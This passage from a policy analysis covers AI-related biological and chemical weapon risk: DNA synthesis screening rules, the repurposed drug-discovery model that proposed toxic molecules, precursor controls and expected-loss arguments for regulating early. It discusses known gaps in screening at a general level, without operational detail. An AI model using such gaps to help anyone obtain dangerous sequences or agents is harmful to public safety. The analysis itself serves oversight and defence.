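Hopkins responds to the worry that regulation would stifle research by saying that the AI Act reserves its strictest duties for the most powerful models and exempts academic work. But the academic exemption could also cover many of the open models that cause concern. Removing it would put the burden of compliance on academic researchers, who are least able to carry it.

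Regulating only a short list of models would largely avoid that choice. In testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let CAISI, the federal testing centre, define the "narrow subset" of biological models that pose risks to society. Developers could then be required to submit those models for testing before release, preferably at the government's expense, while the great majority of biologists carried on as they do now.

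## Controls on synthetic DNA and chemical precursors

A short list of dangerous biological models would not affect copies that people have already downloaded. But a design from one of those copies is a text file, and most people who want the physical DNA order it from a company. The company can check the order whether the sequence came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a published paper. This gives regulators a second chance to stop misuse, which works even if people misjudged the model's risk.

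Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before making the material. The idea is older than the concern about AI. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA, without starting from a live virus, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, recount. Four years later, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a piece of the smallpox genome, which arrived at a house in London. It was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000:

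78 / 185,000 = 0.04 per cent

The reporter had consulted scientists to minimize the risk, but the story still embarrassed the industry because the supplier had sent part of the smallpox genome to a company that didn't exist.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key chokepoint for stopping misuse, but people can also get pathogens in other ways. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, for example, did not need a DNA supplier.

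### From order to delivery

Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which they founded in 2009 to agree on a common screening procedure. This procedure and the US government's guidance have influenced each other since then, so they are broadly similar.

A customer gives a name, an institution and a delivery address, and the supplier compares the name with official lists of prohibited buyers. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It has to look at proteins as well as DNA, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the software can start reading each strand at any of three positions:

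2 strands × 3 starting positions = 6 possible translations

The 2010 US guidance recommended checking all six reading frames. It also used a "best match" rule, which flagged an order if its closest match in the database came from a regulated organism. The rule was meant to avoid holding up orders for ordinary genes that regulated organisms share with harmless relatives.

When the software flags a sequence, a person takes over. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A laboratory that has published on a virus for years will usually get the DNA, but a customer whose stated purpose doesn't match their job, or who wants to pay in an unusual way, can expect more questions.

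The supplier may then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse. The American guidance advises suppliers to contact the FBI if they can't resolve a serious concern. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find this step difficult, because customers expect them to keep unpublished research confidential.

Finally, the supplier keeps records. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping them for eight years, which was how long prosecutors had to bring charges under a federal law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose. If screening fails, investigators can use the records to trace a delivered sequence back to its buyer.

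An inspector can test screening software by running a set of sequences through it and counting its mistakes. It is much harder to score a reviewer's decision that a graduate student's explanation sounded plausible. EBRC (2025), an American engineering-biology consortium, told the government that customer checks, reports to the police and record keeping had no measurable standards. A supplier could therefore pass a strict test of its software and still be careless about checking its customers.

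### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful orders are presumably very rare, which makes screening laborious even with good software. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one order in a million is harmful, and that the software flags 97 per cent of harmful orders but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. For every million orders:

harmful orders flagged = 1 × 0.97 = 0.97

harmless orders flagged = 999,999 × 0.01 = about 10,000

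harmless orders reviewed for each harmful one found = 10,000 / 0.97 = about 10,300

A flagged order picked at random would have about a 1 in 10,300 chance of being harmful, even though the software sounds highly accurate. If each review took 20 minutes, checking every flagged order would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. That averages 12 seconds per order screened, which seems manageable. A reviewer who has cleared thousands of harmless orders may stop expecting to find a harmful one, which is a greater worry than the time required.

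Better detection hardly changes the workload. If the software caught 99 per cent of harmful orders, reviewers would still see about 10,100 harmless ones for each harmful one. Reducing false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent has a much larger effect:

1,000 / 0.97 = about 1,030

Checking customers in advance also helps, because a reviewer who already knows that a laboratory studies a particular virus can clear its order quickly.

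The cost of expert review matters commercially because it isn't falling as DNA gets cheaper. According to Epstein and colleagues, suppliers told the government in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of their costs. Gammack complains that a provider may win an order by skipping screening. Partly for that reason, his company is one of several asking Congress to regulate them.

### From matching lists to predicting function

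The 2010 guidance advised suppliers to screen orders for sequences from the government's list of select agents, and to check foreign orders against the export-control list as well. Suppliers did not have to decide which sequences were dangerous, and they had no good way to do so. A National Academies study published that year found that nobody could yet predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

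Screening synthetic DNA against a list of regulated organisms wastes reviewers' time if it flags every gene from those organisms. A regulated bacterium has thousands of genes, and many of them only help it feed and grow. This kind of screening also misses harmful genes from unlisted organisms.

DNA screening can also miss a protein that does the same job as a known hazardous one but has a different sequence. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and software measures their similarity by counting the positions at which they agree. Two proteins of 200 amino acids that agree at 190 positions are 95 per cent identical. Many natural pairs are far less alike than this and still work in much the same way, and AI design tools can propose more.

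*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested whether the screening software that suppliers use detects proteins of concern that AI has redesigned. Some of these proteins passed the screening in computer-based tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, so it measured a weakness in the software rather than the chance of an attack. Screening companies issued updates before the paper appeared, which improved detection but did not make it perfect.

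The episode is fairly encouraging, because the companies could repair the software before the public learned of the flaw. But design tools will keep improving, and a supplier that passes a test this year may fail it next year. Hindustan Times notes that somebody has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them.

Regulators have responded by moving towards rules based on what a sequence does. The 2023 American guidance added sequences from unlisted organisms if they contribute to toxicity or disease, but it still covered every sequence unique to a listed organism. A September 2024 federal framework dropped the ordinary genes of listed organisms and kept only those known to contribute to toxicity or disease. Epstein and colleagues describe this change as a significant break with earlier policy.

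Screening by function requires suppliers to judge what a gene does, which is often uncertain. The strongest evidence comes from experiments, but many genes have not been studied experimentally, so suppliers have to infer their function from similar genes that have. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that the US was due to switch from screening by resemblance to screening by function on 13 October 2026, but that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

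A database of dangerous functions would help suppliers but could also serve as a guide for attackers. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), deals with this by encrypting both the database and the customer's order before comparing them. Mehta and Hopkins recommend that regulators test whether software can recognise dangerous sequences instead of prescribing a fixed list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has been developing such tests. Testing seems better than a fixed list, since the agency can change the test as design tools improve and doesn't have to publish the answers.

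### The American policy of November 2026

For most of this history, screening in the United States was voluntary. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also set reporting thresholds for AI models, led to a 2024 framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages of screening. From April 2025, suppliers would check stretches of 200 nucleotides. From October 2026, they would check stretches of 50 and also look for harmful sequences from unlisted organisms.

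President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 interrupted this timetable. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal health department page, stated that an update would follow when the new version was ready. The framework's standing was unclear in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as countermanding it, whereas Ram was still treating the October 2026 deadline as in effect that same month.

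The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6, again applies to people and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, they must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening.) To be certified, a supplier must:

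- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders; and
- keep records for at least eight years.

The largest change is that suppliers no longer vouch for themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm that identify sequences of concern, and test software and suppliers by posing as an attacker. Verified screeners must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. In the invented example, 10,000 of every 10,001 flagged orders were harmless, so officials will need a good way to sort the reports.

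The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but a check at sale can't show what someone will later make with the machine. New machines must reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and only limited offline use is allowed, under conditions that NIST has verified. The rule doesn't cover older machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting from Science.

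A violation of the policy can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, so a university that took federal money while falsely claiming to follow the rules could face a fraud case as well as the loss of a grant. University administrators will probably take this seriously, because a violation could cost them far more than the price of an order.

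The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that the agency's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but he thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum still leaves a gap and expects much more work for biosafety officers. A lower minimum would catch more but also raise more false alarms, because shorter stretches are more likely to match harmless organisms.

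### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money, and somebody planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Some orders from these private buyers may still be screened, because a supplier that has installed verified software for its university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to do so.

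Two bills could extend the duty. S. 3741, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. It would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that the bill covers every supplier selling to American customers and provides for audits and simulated attacks. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

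NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in 2027. Its preferred version would give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules, require a review of those rules every two years, and have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills.

Controls on synthetic DNA have unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints a 3 June appeal in which scientists, technologists and former officials asked Congress to require screening and record keeping by sellers of DNA and of the machines that make it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The letter describes the evidence on present threats as "genuinely mixed"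 and bases its case on the speed of AI progress and on a biosecurity argument that predates chatbots.

The AI executives may well be sincere, but their letter asked Congress to regulate a different industry. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers rather than model developers. This doesn't weaken the case for screening, which many suppliers also support, but it is a reason not to treat the letter as evidence that AI companies would welcome equally strict rules for themselves.

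Large suppliers also have an interest in screening rules. Mehta and Hopkins warn that companies with compliance departments can cope with rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business. They suggest that small suppliers buy screening from specialist firms instead of building their own systems. This should work if those firms compete on price and NIST publishes clear standards.

Some states have tried to act without waiting for Congress. Since 2022, California has required its state university system to develop purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards. Assembly Bill 1864 proposed mandatory screening within the state. Gammack welcomes California's effort but would prefer a national rule, because a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

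### Europe, Britain, New Zealand and the rest of the market

The European Union has proposed the broadest duty. Besides its provisions on biological models, the draft Biotech Act would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders and verify that customers buying sequences of concern have a legitimate use for them. The duty would also cover benchtop synthesisers, and it would apply regardless of who funds the buyer. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, which looks optimistic given how slowly the draft has moved.

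British guidance published in October 2024 asks suppliers to verify every customer and have customers update their details every 18 months. It also asks suppliers and users to keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years. The guidance resembles the American versions, but it is voluntary and is not backed by a threat to withdraw research funding.

New Zealand included mandatory screening in its Gene Technology Bill and left the details to a regulator. The bill then stalled because the governing parties could not agree on its rules for genetically modified organisms. The dispute does not seem to have been about screening, but putting screening in a much larger bill exposed it to delays over other issues.

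| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Funding condition; suppliers vouched for themselves |
| NSTM-6 | In stages until October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Verified software, loss of funding, False Claims Act |
| S. 3741 | Before Congress | All suppliers selling to US customers | Commerce Department rules, audits and tests |
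| EU Biotech Act | Proposed | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits; fines up to 5 per cent of global revenue |
| UK guidance | In use since October 2024 | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | None |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Stalled when last reported | Private suppliers as well as publicly funded ones | A regulator would decide the details |

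Synthetic DNA is easy to post across borders, so national rules give a country only partial protection. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. About 34 per cent of suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. China has no national screening policy, though BGI and some other large Chinese companies belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its procedure.

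American rules could still have some effect abroad, because foreign companies want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and think that requiring everyone who sells there to screen orders could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The second figure assumes that suppliers would also screen some orders from elsewhere. A company that never sells to Americans would have no commercial reason to screen.

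Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applied to the suppliers that screen, the share of all suppliers that would catch a harmful order is:

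0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

That would be the chance of catching a buyer who chose a supplier at random, but a determined buyer would choose deliberately. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep outsiders uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with public accountability, because customers and journalists can't pressure a careless company they can't identify. A sensible compromise would be to test suppliers confidentially and send the results to a regulator that can impose penalties.

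Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She told Science that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons dates from before ChatGPT. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). An American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had a model that proposed new drug molecules and normally steered away from toxic ones. For a conference on the misuse of science, its researchers had the model look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that passed their threshold for predicted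 toxicity:

40,000 / 6 = about 6,700 an hour

Some of the molecules were known chemical weapons, which suggests that the software's predictions had some validity. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known agents.

But nobody made any of the molecules or tested them on living things. Predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike those the model was trained on, so the 40,000 probably included many false positives. The researchers were also specialists using their own software, so the experiment provides no evidence that a chatbot would help a beginner. Someone would still have to produce and release a molecule to use it as a weapon.

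A terrorist might not want a new molecule. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which German chemists had discovered in the 1930s, and struggled to produce and release it. A state might value a new agent more, because doctors and investigators would take longer to identify it. The experiment shows most clearly that software can generate candidate molecules much faster than officials can add chemicals to a control list.

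### Scheduled chemicals and precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close precursors that have almost no other use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research and protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene, which killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

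The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare their countries' relevant production and trade to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its drafters were thinking mainly of national weapons programmes. A factory has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. That threshold is reasonable for finding a government's secret stockpile, but it would not help inspectors detect a terrorist's small purchase.

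The schedules also change slowly. Member states altered them for the first time in November 2019, adding the Novichok group of nerve agents more than 20 months after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention bans toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose. The delay affected routine declaration and inspection, which depend on the schedules.

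National rules on precursors, the ingredients used to make other chemicals, fill part of the gap. Members of the Australia Group require export licences for more than 80 chemical-weapons precursors. Britain's Poisons Act requires businesses to report suspicious transactions in certain chemicals and members of the public to hold a licence for the most dangerous. The United States had a programme that made high-risk chemical sites guard against theft and check their staff against terrorist watch lists, but Congress let it lapse in July 2023. Washington has since tightened the rules for buying DNA, which is an odd priority given that terrorists have actually killed people with chemical weapons.

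The OPCW held its first global conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on AI, which started work in 2025. The OPCW is interested in benefits as well as risks, since the same methods that predict toxicity might help inspectors identify an unfamiliar substance or notice an odd pattern in trade declarations. It has no authority over AI developers, so if the working group recommends safeguards for chemical design software, national governments will have to turn them into law.

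### Why chemistry has no equivalent of the DNA supplier

A DNA order is unusually informative because it includes the complete sequence, which the supplier can compare with what biologists know about similar sequences before making the DNA. The customer also needs a specialised company or machine to turn the sequence into a molecule.

An order for chemical ingredients reveals much less about its purpose than an order for synthetic DNA. An order for a common solvent or industrial acid looks the same whether the buyer makes paint, pesticides or poison, and each supplier sees only its own sales to that buyer. Chemists can often make the same product from different starting materials, so controlling one precursor may only shift buyers to another. Thousands of manufacturers, distributors and shops sell these materials, often in quantities large enough to hide a small diversion.

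Regulators therefore have to rely on several weaker checks, such as export licences, limits on sales to the public, site security and reports of unusual purchases. Each produces its own false alarms, and shopkeepers have less time and training to investigate them than staff at a DNA company.

Custom synthesis firms, which make molecules to order, are the closest chemical equivalent to DNA suppliers. They receive the full chemical structure, so they could compare it with the schedules and use software to estimate its toxicity. No American or European law appears to require them to screen every order, as NSTM-6 requires of certified DNA suppliers. Such a rule would be worth considering, although many cancer drugs are highly toxic by design, and reviewers would again spend most of their time on legitimate orders. It would also miss anyone who bought ordinary ingredients and did the chemistry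 themselves, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

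## The case for regulating before harm has occurred

Developers test chatbots and suppliers screen DNA orders partly to prevent a kind of attack that no one has publicly documented. Anticipatory regulation sets rules for harms that people think are possible but that have not yet occurred. It is common in other fields; for instance, governments license a new type of nuclear reactor before anyone switches it on.

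The case for regulating AI models before harm has occurred combines four claims. A small chance of an enormous loss is worth paying to reduce, some harms cannot be undone, rules take years to prepare, and developers would bear only part of the loss. Each claim rests on testable premises, and some are better supported than others.

### Expected loss

An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $100, so a precaution that removes the danger is worth buying for less than $100. There is no record of past AI-enabled epidemics from which to calculate the probability of one, so researchers have asked people to estimate it.

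Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news story on Wish Pittsburgh. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

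rise in annual probability = 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 percentage points

added expected deaths = 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 a year

This is a minimum, because an epidemic had to kill at least 100,000 people to count. It is also an average over many years. A rise of 1.2 percentage points means roughly one extra epidemic every 83 years, with no extra deaths in most other years.

The estimate depends most on the size of the epidemic. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the epidemic in the survey killed only one million people, the same probabilities would give 12,000 added deaths a year.

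Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached that total by a different method. He considered only individuals and very small groups, and multiplied six estimates, from the number of people with a relevant background to the deaths in an epidemic. He estimated that if AI systems became good at coaching people in both laboratory work and planning, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90 per cent range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model estimated a smaller increase in expected deaths, from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti also helped write the 2025 survey and used its results in his model, so the two estimates are not independent.

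Forecasts of still larger disasters swamp both. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses earlier predictions about genetically engineered pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people. In that 2023 paper, specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk about 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than before 2030:

0.0017 × 80 million = 136,000 added expected deaths a year

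Those forecasts covered genetic engineering in general, so only some unknown part of the increase would come from AI.

### How firm the probabilities are

Most of the experts surveyed in 2025 thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey. This result does not establish that the annual risk has been 1.5 per cent since then.

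A later survey by Parry and colleagues suggests otherwise. They questioned 77 experts and forecasters about the Massachusetts laboratory trial after o3 had passed the test, yet the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The respondents were different from the first group, some may not have known about o3, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But passing a written test probably turned out to mean less than the first group had assumed.

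Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that the trial had found no significant uplift, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast fell to 0.2 per cent. If a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the respondents' median forecast would be 0.7 per cent.

Parry and colleagues' respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the first round, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a two-hundredfold difference. The study's definition of "human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, which safeguards on chatbots would do little to prevent.

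### What a rule would have to achieve

A rule does not have to remove all of the added risk to be worth its cost. The share it must remove is:

required share = annual cost of the rule / (added expected deaths × value of preventing one death)

American agencies put the value of preventing a death somewhat above $10 million when they assess safety rules. With that round figure, a rule that cost $1 billion a year would need to remove this much of the added risk in the 2025 survey:

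$1 billion / (1,200 × $10 million) = 8.3 per cent

| Estimate | Annual probability | Deaths per epidemic | Added expected deaths a year | Share a $1 billion rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, smallest epidemic that counts | 0.3 to 1.5 per cent | 100,000 | 1,200 | 8.3 per cent |
| Same probabilities, larger epidemic | 0.3 to 1.5 per cent | 1 million | 12,000 | 0.8 per cent |
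| Parry and colleagues, if models made novices five times as successful | 0.3 to 0.7 per cent | 100,000 | 400 | 25 per cent |
| Righetti | 0.15 to 1.0 per cent | About 1.4 million, implied by his totals | 12,000 | 0.8 per cent |
| Illustrative sceptic | 0.005 to 0.025 per cent | 100,000 | 20 | More than all of it |

The sceptic in the last row starts from the lowest quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasts and assumes AI multiplies the risk by five. Removing all of that added risk would be worth $200 million a year, so a rule costing $1 billion a year would cost more than it could save. A testing programme costing $20 million a year would break even if it removed a tenth of the added risk. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 60 could therefore agree on cheap measures even if they disagree about expensive ones.

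These sums leave out illness, economic damage and fear, which would all strengthen the case for a rule. The results also depend on what counts as a cost. If a safeguard delays a useful drug, the harm to people who would have taken it should count too.

Whether a rule could remove enough of the risk is a separate premise. The Forecasting Research Institute reports experts' answers for an extreme scenario in which AI lets half of non-experts synthesise a flu virus. The median risk was 1.25 per cent without new precautions and 0.4 per cent with them:

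(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 89 per cent of the added risk removed

The 89 per cent reduction is very encouraging, but today's rules cannot be credited with it, because the precautions were much stricter than any current law. They combined protection against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) with compulsory screening of DNA orders in the major economies and a requirement that frontier models have closed weights. None of the four AI laws bans open weights, and the American screening policy applies only to buyers with federal money.

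### Can invented probabilities justify anything?

A critic could fairly object that anyone can inflate an expected loss by imagining a worse disaster. Suppose someone claims, with no evidence, that a certain model has a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing a billion people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, almost as many as in the survey, and raising the claimed death toll to two billion would double it.

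Refusing to use numbers doesn't solve this. A government that declines to act has in effect decided that the expected loss is too small to justify acting, but it hasn't explained how it reached that conclusion. Opponents can challenge a stated probability by asking where it came from, whether people who forecast well on other questions agree with it, and what evidence would change it. The one-in-a-million claim fails all three tests. The survey estimates do somewhat better. The 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.18 per cent before they saw its results and 0.10 per cent afterwards, below the group as a whole but well above zero.

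Regulators can also test a rule against a range of estimates instead of multiplying one probability by one death toll. The case for a rule is fragile if it looks worthwhile only when deaths run into the hundreds of millions. Regulators can have more confidence in a rule that still looks worthwhile with the smallest epidemic in the survey and a forecast several times below the median. They should test claims about benefits the same way, since it is just as easy to invent a small chance that an unrestricted model will cure cancer.

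### Harm that nobody can recall

A government can order a company to repair a faulty car, but it cannot undo an epidemic or recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to spend resources now to keep the ability to prevent it later. He compares this to buying an option in finance.

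Releasing a hypothetical AI model would bring $100 million in benefits, but the model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case the expected harm is $1 billion. Waiting a year for better tests would reduce the benefits to $90 million, and for simplicity the tests are always correct.

release now = $100 million − (0.05 × $1 billion) = $50 million

wait, then release only if safe = 0.95 × $90 million = $85.5 million

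Immediate release has an expected net benefit of $50 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is still better. Waiting loses its advantage if the chance of danger falls below about 1.1 per cent, or if the developer would learn nothing from another year of testing.

The calculation applies mainly to open weights, because a developer that can still withdraw its model gives up much less by releasing it early. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for stricter checks before an open release than for delaying every chatbot.

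Restrictions can also cause irreversible harm. If a restriction delays a treatment, patients may die before the regulator lifts it, and a university group that disbands because of a restriction may never re-form. Restrictions and model releases are both irreversible to some degree, but a release is the clearer case.

### Years for rules, months for models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, five years and four months later. The American policy on synthetic DNA was also slow to arrive. New frontier models, by contrast, appear every few months. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, calls the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge", quoted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

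Governments sometimes move faster after a clear warning. Congress passed a law tightening control of dangerous pathogens in June 2002, eight months after the anthrax letters. But the final regulations did not appear until 2005, and Congress had acted in response to deaths.

A government can speed up a statute more easily than a testing institute, which needs experienced virologists who can't be trained quickly. This lead time is a strong reason to start building up staff, laboratories and reporting channels now. It is a weaker reason to fix detailed prohibitions now, because a legislature could draft them in advance and pass them when the evidence arrives. Past forecasting errors also favour starting early, since most of the experts in the 2025 survey misjudged the timing of the virology result by at least five years.

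### Costs that fall on other people

Most victims of an epidemic would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company whose model contributed to it, so their losses would be what economists call an external cost, one that falls on people outside the transaction. Bankruptcy would cap what the company paid them. Safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers also cost money to run, and a company that pays for them may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A rule that binds all companies removes that disadvantage.

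Developers spend money on safeguards before any law requires it, because they care about their reputations and no doubt about the harm itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened safeguards when they were unsure whether a model was dangerous. The external cost is therefore a reason to expect developers to provide some protection but too little, particularly if they are in financial trouble.

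Outsiders also benefit from AI models. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. A vaccine designed with a chatbot's help would be worth far more to patients than to the chatbot's developer. A regulator that charged developers for all the external harm but ignored the external benefits would discourage work that the public wants.

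Governments face a similar problem. California has about 0.5% of the world's population, so if the deaths were spread evenly around the world and the state counted only its own residents, it would count about six of the survey's 1,200 deaths. National and international rules better match the scale of the harm, though the state where the developers are based may be best able to act.

### The precautionary principle

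In law, the idea of acting before the evidence is complete is called the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. Its many versions differ mainly in how much they require.

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify which measures to take. In 1998 a meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, adopted a strong version. Under that version, precautions should be taken whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without scientific proof of cause and effect, and whoever wants to carry on the activity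 bears the burden of proof.

Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, a developer could release a model only after proving that it would not help anyone make a weapon. No red team or uplift trial can prove that. The four AI laws require only that developers look for the danger and manage it, which is closer to the wording of the Rio Declaration.

European law attaches conditions to the precautionary principle. The EU treaties base environmental policy on it, and the courts have extended it to public health. In February 2000 the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection sought, consistent with measures in similar cases, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as the science develops. Two years later an EU court upheld a ban on feeding one antibiotic to farm animals, although scientists still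 disagreed about how far resistance could spread to people. The court added that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice refers to the precautionary principle in its recitals, alongside a principle of proportionality. Benchmarks, red-team results and uplift trials would probably be enough to show that the risk from chatbots is more than conjecture, because they measure real properties of the models. A rule that classed a particular small model as dangerous without testing it would be harder to defend.

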